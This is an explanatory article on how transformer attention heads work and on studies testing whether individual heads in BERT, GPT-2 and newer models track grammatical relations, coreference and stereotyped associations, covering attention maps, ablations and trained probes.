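# Attention heads in language models that encode grammar, semantic relations and social bias

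## What an attention head computes and what it means for one to encode something

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from one word to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and most large language models since then use some version of it. They remarked, based on a few plotted examples, that many heads show behaviour "related to the syntactic and semantic structure of the sentences". Later research has tried to substantiate this remark, and since 2019 researchers have proposed particular heads that link objects to their verbs, connect words of related meaning, or contribute to stereotyped output.

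Judging a claim that an attention head encodes something requires some arithmetic, because a head performs two separate computations and the usual picture of a head shows only one of them. It also requires care with the word "encode", which different studies use for very different findings.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), and Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Words can split in odd ways. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*) give the example of "Ralph", which is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one.

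The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 4,096 in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 (Llama 3 8B). Early transformers add a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block (MLP). BERT-base and the small version of GPT-2 each have 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, and the largest Llama 3 has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128. If someone searches that many heads for one that follows a grammatical rule, the best match will look good partly by luck.

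Neither the heads nor the feed-forward block replaces a token's vector. Each adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, one layer turns the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

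(Models also rescale the vector before each block. Most analyses fold this step, layer normalization, into the neighbouring weights.)

The second formula contains only position $i$, so the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector on its own. Only heads take input from elsewhere in the text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The main reason to look for grammar in heads is that if the vector at "mice" contains anything about the word "chase", some head put it there.

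The model multiplies the last vector by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the last vector is a sum that includes each head's output, each logit is also a sum, with one term per head. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a single head directly raised the logit of "she" relative to that of "he". This calculation leaves out the head's indirect effects, which come from changing the input of later components.

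The stream itself is harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. All of these neurons write into the same space, and what one component writes stays there unless another cancels it.

### One head, step by step

Each head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the vectors in the residual stream into shorter ones:

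$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

The query $q_i$ works like a search term for position $i$, the keys $k_j$ like labels to match against it, and the values $v_j$ like the contents behind the labels. In BERT-base these vectors have 64 numbers each (768 divided among 12 heads). The head compares the query with every key it can see by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and scales the result by the square root of their length $d_h$:

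$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues explain that the scaling keeps scores from growing too large. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so with 64 entries the scores have a standard deviation of 8. Scores that large push the next step towards all-or-nothing weights, where the training signal nearly vanishes. Dividing the scores by 8 returns their standard deviation to 1.

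The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}.$$

The table of all these weights, one row per token, is the head's attention map. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, the output projection, which brings it back to the full width of the residual stream:

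$$\text{head}(i) = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The original paper instead describes this last step as joining the averages of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent because the large matrix splits into one block per head, which is why we can speak of a single head's contribution.

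The heads in Llama 3 are not fully separate, because the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that the 8B model has 32 query heads and 8 key-value pairs per layer, so four heads share each pair. Those four heads can attend to different tokens, but they all use the same values.

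### A worked example

In a hypothetical model processing the sentence "Cats chase mice", the residual stream has only four coordinates. The first marks nouns, the second marks verbs, and the third marks tokens that come right after a verb. An earlier head, which attends to the previous token, has already filled in the third coordinate. The fourth is still empty.

Now add a head of width 1, so that the square root is 1 and drops out. Its query matrix multiplies the third coordinate by 3. Its key matrix picks out the second coordinate, and so does its value matrix. Its output matrix doubles the result and puts it in the fourth coordinate. The query at "mice" is then 3, and the head compares it with the three keys:

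| Token | Residual stream | Key | Score from "mice" | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| chase | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.909 | 1 |
| mice | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |

The exponentials of the scores are 1, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 22.1, gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is 0.909, so the head adds (0, 0, 0, 1.82) to the vector at "mice", which becomes (1, 0, 1, 1.82). The object attends to its verb, and any later component can use the fourth coordinate to detect that a verb governs "mice".

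Real heads are not this tidy, because information in a real model lies along directions that mix hundreds of coordinates. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. But heads with this attention pattern do exist. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues report in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that direct objects attend to their verbs in BERT's head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10).

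The third coordinate of "Cats" is 0, so its query is 0, all its scores are equal, and its weights are one third each. Because of the softmax, a head must always attend to something. Clark and colleagues noticed that many BERT heads put most of their weight on the marker that separates two pieces of text. They suspect that attending to this marker serves as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when the head's function does not apply.

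### Where a head looks and what it writes

If the output matrix in the example multiplied by 0 instead of 2, the attention map would stay the same, with 91% of the weight on "chase", but the head would write nothing. If the output matrix still multiplied by 2 but the value matrix picked out the noun coordinate instead of the verb coordinate, the map would again be unchanged, but the head would write 0.18 instead of 1.82. The 0.18 would come entirely from the two nouns, which the head barely attends to.

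The formulas allow a clean split between the two jobs. Put the matrices together in pairs, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, and the head becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{head}(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}.$$

The query-key matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix determines what the head writes to the residual stream from those tokens. In the toy head, each is a four-by-four matrix with one nonzero entry. In BERT-base, each is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64, so a head can respond to only a small part of what the stream contains.

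An attention map records only where a head attends. Ferrando and colleagues criticise methods that rely on attention weights alone because they overlook the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. For grammar and gender, a more serious problem is that these methods also overlook what information the vectors carry. Elhage and colleagues mention heads, in models somewhat larger than the ones they analysed in detail, that copy "some mixture of gender, plurality, and tense" from nearby words and so help the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. The attention map of such a head shows which words it attends to, but the output-value part determines whether it copies their gender or number.

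The split also has unwanted side effects, which Elhage and colleagues call "bugs" and often found in the weights of a one-layer transformer. For example, a head that attends back to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". But what the head writes depends only on the word it attends to, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

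By layer 8 of a deeper model, the vector at "chase" holds the word and everything that seven layers of heads and feed-forward blocks have added to it. A head that attends to that position can therefore read more than the word itself. The toy head already depended on this, because it could tell "mice" from "Cats" only by a mark that an earlier head had added.

### Encoders and decoders

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token on both sides. Devlin and colleagues could not train such a model to predict the next word, because attention would give it indirect access to that word. Instead, they selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context. Models of this kind are called encoders.

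GPT-2 and Llama are decoders. They predict the next token from the ones before it, so a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

A token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so grammatical heads can look different in decoders and encoders. In "Cats chase mice", the object can attend to its verb in both kinds of model, but the subject can attend to its verb only in an encoder. In a decoder, any link between them must run from "chase" back to "Cats". An English article comes before its noun, so "the" can never attend to its noun in a decoder. A finding about BERT may therefore have no direct counterpart in GPT-2, or the counterpart may run in the opposite direction.

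### Grammar, meaning and stereotype

A dependency relation is a labelled grammatical link between a word and the word it depends on, its syntactic parent. In "Cats chase mice" the parent of "mice" is "chase", and the label is direct object. Each word has one parent at most, while a parent can have several dependents. (Linguists call the parent the "head", an unlucky clash with attention heads.)

Coreference holds between expressions that refer to the same thing, like "the key" and "it" in "Maria lost the key and found it again". It often spans more text than a dependency does. Clark and colleagues treat coreference as a semantic task, and a more challenging one than finding dependencies.

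A semantic relation connects words by what they mean, whether or not grammar connects them in the sentence. For example, a finger is part of a hand, and a sparrow is a kind of bird. A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group, such as that nurses are women. A language model reproduces this stereotype if, for example, it gives "she" a much higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that" when nothing in the text indicates the nurse's gender.

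These categories overlap. Suppose a head attends from "she" to "nurse" in "The nurse said she was tired". This could be ordinary coreference, which a competent reader also resolves, and it would be evidence of stereotyping only if the head treated "he" differently.

To tell such cases apart, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as "The nurse said she was tired" and "The nurse said he was tired". Any difference in the model's response must come from the changed word. Comparing the two is a small experiment that changes the model's input, so by itself it doesn't show where in the model the difference arises.

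### What "this head encodes X" can mean

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, list some forty named types of head, among them a "syntactic head", a "name mover head" and a "truthfulness head". The names sound alike, but the evidence behind a name can be anything from a pattern in a plot to a worked-out mechanism. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, sets out a ladder of five claims, from weakest to strongest, and places the result of a careful ablation experiment on GPT-2 no higher than the third. Applied to a head that supposedly encodes the direct object, the ladder looks like this:

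| Claim | What it asserts | Studies that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's attention falls on the verb more often than a simple rule would predict | Comparing attention maps with annotated sentences |
| Decodability | A classifier can recover the relation from the head's internal values | Trained probes |
| Effect of an intervention | Changing the head's output changes what the model does | Ablation; patching, which copies values in from another run |
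| Specific causal contribution | The change exceeds that from comparable heads, and is larger for direct objects than for other tasks | Ablation with matched controls, fresh test sentences and off-target tasks |
| Known mechanism | An account of what makes the head attend, what it writes and which later parts use it | Circuit tracing, together with inspection of the weights and tests in new contexts |

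The first row includes the simple rule because a head that always attends to the previous token will connect "mice" to "chase" without any sensitivity to grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore compare each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place the main division between the second claim and the third. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. Correlation and decodability are both associations, however accurate the probe. In their example, a probe reads parts of speech from BERT's internal vectors with over 97% accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information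 that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it apparently made little use of that information.

An intervention avoids this objection but raises others. According to Joshi and colleagues, it supports the claim that changing this component changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not follow that the component is *the* mechanism. Setting a head's output to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may itself cause part of the damage. The absence of damage is not very informative either, since another head may do the same job.

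The fourth claim requires comparisons. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores a head by how much removing it hurts performance on one kind of prompt, minus the most it hurts performance on any other kind. The study also shows most clearly how much the fourth claim can differ from the fifth, though its tasks involve arithmetic, dates and times rather than grammar.

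In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875 (a factor of about six and a half in probability), compared with at most 0.486 on other prompts. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, at the prompt positions only, repaired 82% of the damage. Simple classifiers could also read the type of task from the selected heads. These results meet the usual standards for saying that the leading head has a role in adding times, but they don't show that it encodes addition. To test that, Quirke copied the head's state from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This moved the model towards the sum by 1.209, as expected if the state carried "add". But a control patch from a prompt that asked for the *same* computation as the target moved it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context from the prompt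 and nothing as specific as addition.

Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and does not rule out that a portable "add" exists in components the study did not test. The result is still a strong reason not to infer a higher claim on the ladder from several lower ones. The ladder ranks claims by strength, but each claim is a separate finding.

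Inspecting weights fits the ladder least well. We can work out what a head would do with a given input from the matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, without running the model. But the matrices do not show whether such inputs occur in practice, or whether any later component uses what the head writes. So inspecting weights can reveal part of a mechanism, but establishing the mechanism requires other evidence.

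*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether models' explanations of their own decisions draw on the cues that drove those decisions. It treats passing a test as necessary but not sufficient for establishing a causal claim. By the same standard, failing a test means only that the claim is "not established" for the pathway tested, because the model may use the information by another route.

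## Grammar read directly from attention maps

The simplest way to look for grammar in a head is to check which word it attends to most from each word. If the head attends from "mice" to "chase" more than to any other word, we count "chase" as its prediction for the syntactic parent of "mice" and compare that with a linguist's annotation. The test needs no training and leaves the model unchanged. Clark and colleagues ran it on all 144 heads of BERT-base in 2019. At best, the test supports the first claim on Huang's ladder, that a head's attention correlates with a grammatical relation.

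### Scoring a sentence by hand

Linguists annotate words, but attention runs between tokens, so researchers must first combine the attention to and from the pieces of any split word. Clark and colleagues did this for the roughly 8% of words in their data that were split. They summed the attention going to a word's pieces and averaged the attention coming from them, which keeps every row of the attention map summing to 1.

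Suppose a hypothetical head reads "The dog chased a small squirrel", and the tokenizer splits the last word into "squir" and "rel". From "small", the head gives 0.25 to "squir", 0.30 to "rel" and 0.35 to "chased". The most-attended token is "chased", but the whole word "squirrel" gets 0.55 and wins. Going the other way, "squir" gives 0.5 to "chased" and "rel" gives it 0.3, so the word "squirrel" gives it 0.4. The full set of predictions might look like this:

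| Word | Relation | Parent | Most-attended word | Next word to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | Determiner | dog | dog (right) | dog (right) |
| dog | Subject | chased | The (wrong) | chased (right) |
| a | Determiner | squirrel | squirrel (right) | small (wrong) |
| small | Adjective modifier | squirrel | squirrel (right) | squirrel (right) |
| squirrel | Direct object | chased | chased (right) | none (wrong) |

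We leave out "chased" because it is the root of the sentence and has no parent. The head gets four of the other five words right, an unlabelled attachment score (UAS) of 80%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always picks the next word (last column) scores 60% without using any grammar.

That rule is a fixed-offset baseline, which uses the offset that works best for each relation across the whole corpus. For direct objects in Clark and colleagues' data, the best rule picks the word two places to the left of the object. This works for "chased a squirrel" but picks "a" in our sentence because of the extra adjective. A head that still attends to the verb when the distance changes must be using something other than distance.

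### The best heads in BERT

Clark and colleagues used *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. They tried each head in both directions, with the dependent attending to its parent and the parent attending to its dependent, and reported the best head for each relation. These are some of their results:

| Relation | Example (dependent → parent) | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
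|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the → cat | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | mice → chase | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary | was → seen | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive | its → tail | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | table → on | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective modifier | small → squirrel | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun modifier | oil → price | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
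| Subject | cats → chase | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Clausal complement | left → said | 8-1 | 48.8% | 12.4% |

The results for determiners and direct objects are strong. The noun-modifier result is not evidence that the head tracks that relation, since a 0.2-point lead over the baseline for the best of 144 heads could easily arise by chance. But the same head, 4-10, doubles the baseline on passive auxiliaries, so it can't simply be attending to the next word, and its accuracy on one relation doesn't reliably predict what it does on others.

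The heads also differ from the annotation in regular ways. In a phrase like "the company's profit", the treebank labels "company" as the dependent of "profit", but in head 7-6 the "'s" attends to "profit" instead. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct. They took such disagreements as a sign that the behaviour is a by-product of learning to predict words, since BERT was trained without human annotation.

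The large margins are probably not luck. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, selected heads on one set of sentences and scored them on another. Under a slightly modified annotation scheme, their best single head for objects reached 84.9%, against 39.2% for the best offset. For most relations within a clause, ten annotated sentences were enough to pick heads that beat the baseline.

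Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on coreference. They checked whether the main word of an expression that refers back to something attends most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing. Head 5-4 succeeded 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier expression scored 27%, choosing the nearest one with the same main word scored 52%, and a rule-based system that also checks number, gender and person scored 69%. So the head does more than match identical words. On ordinary noun phrases it scored 58%, against 60% for the rule-based system, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms. A neural system built for the task scored 83% on a roughly comparable test.

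### Specialists without a generalist

None of these heads can parse a sentence. Across all relations, Clark and colleagues' best head had an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 34.5, compared with 26.3 for always choosing the next word.

Part of the problem might be the scoring, since linking each word to the one it attends to most need not produce a tree. Two words can even attend most to each other. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) therefore added a second method, the maximum spanning tree. It treats each attention weight as the strength of a possible link and finds the tree that connects all the words with the greatest total strength. A strong link can be left out if it would close a loop.

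Htut and colleagues tested the large version of BERT, which has 384 heads, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained longer on more data. They ignored the direction of links when scoring, which is more lenient. With the most-attended-word method, BERT's best heads again did well on objects (86.4% against 40.5% for the best fixed-offset baseline) and determiners (96.3% against 56.7%), but they only slightly beat the baseline on adjectives (84.0% against 78.7%). A BERT with random weights got 12.9% on objects, so these patterns come from training, not the architecture.

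Htut and colleagues' best spanning trees were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though they gave the method the correct root of each sentence. They concluded that some BERT heads track particular grammatical relations, but no single head captures the grammar of whole sentences well.

These scores may not reliably measure how much grammar a model has learned, because the ranking of BERT and RoBERTa depended on how the researchers read the attention maps. When they used the best single head for each relation, RoBERTa trailed BERT on nearly every relation and reached only 69.3% for objects, even though it is generally the stronger model. With spanning trees, RoBERTa did better than BERT on the four relations they compared.

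Even specialized heads often cover only part of their relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues show one BERT head that links an adjective to its noun when they are at most two positions apart, and another that does so at longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". Averaging the maps of up to four heads raised accuracy on subjects from 62.7% to 76.0%. When they built trees from these groups, using 48 different heads in all, the UAS rose from 37.4 with one head per relation and direction to 52.0. A classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on all the heads' maps, with word vectors as extra input, reached 77 on their data. The grammatical information in the maps is spread over many heads, so looking for a single subject head may be a mistake.

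Constituency grammar, an alternative to dependency grammar, groups words into nested phrases, so that "a small squirrel" is a noun phrase inside the verb phrase "chased a small squirrel". Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, looked for phrases by comparing the attention patterns of neighbouring words. If two neighbours have very different patterns, there is probably a phrase boundary between them. The method splits the sentence at the largest difference, then splits each part the same way until only single words remain.

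The best BERT head scored 39.47 on the usual measure of overlap with the correct phrases, and trees that always branch to the right scored 39.46. This near-tie is less informative than it looks, because Luo's method includes a correction that favours right-branching trees. The scores for individual phrase types differ much more. The best heads recovered 46% of noun phrases, against 25% for right-branching trees, and 65% of adverb phrases, against 38%. They did slightly worse than right-branching trees on verb phrases, where branching to the right is a good strategy. As with dependencies, some heads fit particular structures well but none fits the whole sentence.

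### Word order and other languages

English is an easy language for this test because its word order is rigid, so a head that attends to a fixed relative position will often land on the right word. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) therefore examined multilingual BERT, a model trained on 104 languages, using 1,000 sentences translated into each of 18 languages.

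Ravishankar and colleagues extracted a spanning tree from each head and compared it with a baseline that links neighbouring words. The best head beat the baseline in every language, but the margin varied widely. It recovered 53% of links in Czech, compared with the baseline's 40%, and 47% against 36% in English, but only 41% against 40% in French. The researchers could not explain why French and Italian did so badly. One head, 10-8, gave the best trees in seven of the languages.

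The result for subjects is the most convincing. English subjects usually come just before the verb, and the best fixed offset finds 39% of them. In Hindi, the object and its modifiers usually stand between the subject and the verb, so the best offset finds only 10%. Head 3-9 finds 60% of subject links in English and 52% in Hindi, which a head that only tracked position could not do.

Limisiewicz and colleagues had less success when they used groups of heads to build trees in nine languages. Their trees beat simple branching trees in English, German, French, Czech, Finnish and Indonesian, and narrowly in Japanese. In Turkish they scored 29.3 against 38.8 for the baseline, and in Korean 28.8 against 49.3. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on less text in Turkish, Korean and Japanese, and that this explains the weaker results. However, these languages also put the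 verb last, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a trained probe recovers each grammatical relation from models' internal vectors. Two factors predicted most of the differences between relations: (1) how far apart the related words usually are and how much that distance varies, and (2) how diverse the parent words are. This held across a range of model sizes and architectures. The study did not use attention maps, but it suggests that a high score on a short, regular relation is weak evidence of abstract grammar in any kind of test.

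Ravishankar and colleagues also trained multilingual BERT to parse, after which its best head recovered 71% of links in English, up from 47%, and 78% in Czech, up from 53%. These scores come from the same sentences used for training, so they show what attention maps can hold, not how well the heads generalise. Training only the value matrices worked about as well as training only the query and key matrices, even though attention weights are computed from queries and keys. This is probably because changing the output of early heads changes the input to later heads, and therefore where they attend. An attention map thus reflects the earlier layers as well as the head's own weights.

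### GPT-2 and the first token

Decoders need a different version of the test, because a word cannot attend to anything after it. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the small GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They measured the share of each head's attention that connects two tokens in a dependency relation, in either direction, instead of taking the most-attended word. This share was highest in the middle layers.

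The GPT-2 head with the highest share, 42%, was 4-11 (counting from 0). This head hardly responds to the content of the sentence. It attends to the previous token almost every time, and 42% of neighbouring tokens in the corpus are in a dependency relation. Its high share therefore reflects position rather than grammar, which is clear only from a comparison with that baseline.

Vig and Belinkov also looked for the sentences with the strongest attention in each head. In head 11-10, the last word of a long noun phrase attends to the phrase's main noun. In "the prospects of … assistance in another war with Germany", for example, "Germany" attends to "prospects". They think this helps GPT-2 predict the verb that follows. Other heads link acronyms to the words they abbreviate, or commas to a preceding place name. These patterns make sense for a model that predicts the next token, but choosing the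 most extreme examples makes any head look more consistent than it is.

More recently, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted the method in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* to follow GPT-2 and Pythia models through training. For each word, they take the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. The weights in the two directions are on different scales. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the tenth word divides its attention among ten positions, an average of 0.1 each, while later words divide theirs among about 500, an average of 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox report that correcting for this made little difference. They also choose the best head separately for each relation before averaging, so their UAS is not comparable with the 34.5 that Clark and colleagues give for a single head used for all relations.

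All these studies discard a large share of the attention before scoring it. Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token, which received 57% of GPT-2's attention on average and more than 97% in some heads. Clark and colleagues similarly found that BERT's separator token received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, whereas an even spread would give it about 1/64.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to the separator is a "no-op". They doubt that the separator collects a summary of the text for other heads to read, because a position that collects information should attend broadly, and the separators give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. They also calculated how strongly BERT's prediction error responds to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, it hardly responded to the weights on separators, which fits the no-op explanation.

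Large language models still attend heavily to the first token, a pattern now usually called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this is useful to the model. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token in particular is suited to the role. Every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so its vector contains no information from the rest of the text.

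Removing these positions is reasonable if we want to know which *word* a head attends to most. But a head with 97% of its attention on the first token then still produces a prediction for every word, based on how it divides the remaining 3%. High accuracy therefore shows that the head attends to the right word more than to other words, not that it transfers much information from it. Sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of research on sinks in text and vision models, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured, global information that affects the output.

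### From attention weights to function

Attention maps leave out the size of the vectors that the weights multiply, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of each vector after weighting. In the notation used earlier, the contribution from word $j$ to word $i$ is

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert.$$

Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its attention on a separator whose transformed vector has length 0.2, and 0.08 on a verb whose transformed vector has length 5. Multiplying attention by length gives contributions of 0.18 for the separator and 0.40 for the verb. The verb contributes more than twice as much, although it is barely visible on the attention map. This measure corrects the most obvious fault of attention maps, but it doesn't show what information the vectors carry.

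A broader dispute began when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied text classifiers and question-answering models, mostly recurrent networks (which read text one word at a time) with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attended words should also matter by other measures, and attending to different words should change the prediction.

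Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably show which words a model's prediction depended on. The average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", which seems a sensible reason for its prediction. Jain and Wallace constructed another set of weights that attended to "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same.

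Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention with parts that were trained together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand for each text, as Jain and Wallace did, does not show that any trained model would attend that way. Even if several explanations fit a prediction, the weights the model used can still provide one of them.

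To support this, they first forced attention to be uniform. On a news-classification task, the score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task can't show whether attention matters. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained a second model to make similar predictions with different attention, and used each model's weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and only 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights evidently held information about which words matter, though the second model's weights did equally well on one of the four datasets.

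Clark and colleagues answered Jain and Wallace differently, writing that they were asking what BERT had learned, not why it made a particular prediction. On this view, a head that follows direct objects would be interesting even if some tasks never used it. This is a fair defence, but it limits what their results show. A transformer has many heads in each layer and a residual stream that bypasses all of them, so a head can follow a relation perfectly while the model's output depends on something else.

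*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tested EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual decoder, on translations that require information from the context, such as the gender of a pronoun. Many heads attended strongly to the relevant words, but forcing that attention up to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. If those heads were already contributing as much as they could, lowering their attention should reduce accuracy. The study varied the attention of two such heads from 0.01 to 0.99 and concluded that neither was crucial for resolving the ambiguity, possibly because other heads attend to the same words.

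Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformers published up to July 2025. In that review, 69% of the studies covered only English, 30% of all results concerned BERT, and 81% of the work was purely observational. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes heads for specific syntactic relations as "amply shown" to exist, but four of the five studies it cites for this date from 2018 and 2019. The description is fair for BERT, but the kind of per-relation accuracies that supported this claim in 2019 are much harder to find for current models.

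Researchers who study newer models tend to start from interventions instead. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using attention maps to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) skips the maps and copies the outputs of individual heads from one translation prompt into another. In Llama 3 8B, one head (layer 14, head 25) strongly influenced the translation's sentence structure. Aya Expanse, another multilingual model, also had one such head, while in a third model, mGPT, the effect was spread more widely. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reverses the order of the early BERT studies. It ranks heads by how much patching them changes the choice of verb form, keeps the top 20 for each language, and then compares where those heads attend.

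## Trained probes on attention heads

The tests described so far use only the largest weight in one attention map at a time. A trained probe instead uses a small classifier. Researchers freeze the language model and train the classifier on some of the model's internal values for annotated sentences. The classifier can combine evidence from many heads and use their outputs as well as their attention weights. However, a classifier trained on grammar may do well because of what it learned in training, regardless of what the language model encodes.

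### Combining all the heads

Clark and colleagues built a probe that takes the attention weights of all 144 BERT heads and predicts the syntactic parent of each word. The probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, a^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k\, a^{(k)}_{ji}\Big),$$

where $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$. Each head gets two learned weights because some heads attend from parent to dependent and others the opposite way. The whole probe therefore has only 288 numbers to learn.

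For example, a probe might learn $u_k = 4$ for one direct-object head and zero for every other head. If that head, for the word "mice" in "Cats chase mice", puts 0.90 of its attention on "chase" and 0.05 on "Cats", the two candidates score 3.6 and 0.2. The exponentials of these scores are 36.6 and 1.2, so "chase" gets a probability of 97%.

The weakness of this version is that the weight of 4 applies to every word, including articles and adverbs, for which a direct-object head is no use. Clark and colleagues' second version makes the weights depend on the two words:

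$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, a^{(k)}_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, a^{(k)}_{ji}\Big).$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, and $\oplus$ concatenates them. For "the" and "cat", the probe can now give most of the weight to head 8-11, the best head for determiners.

| Input to the classifier | UAS |
|---|---|
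| None (always choose the next word) | 26 |
| Attention maps from a BERT with random weights, plus word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words, no attention | 58 |
| BERT's attention maps | 61 |
| BERT's attention maps, plus word vectors | 77 |

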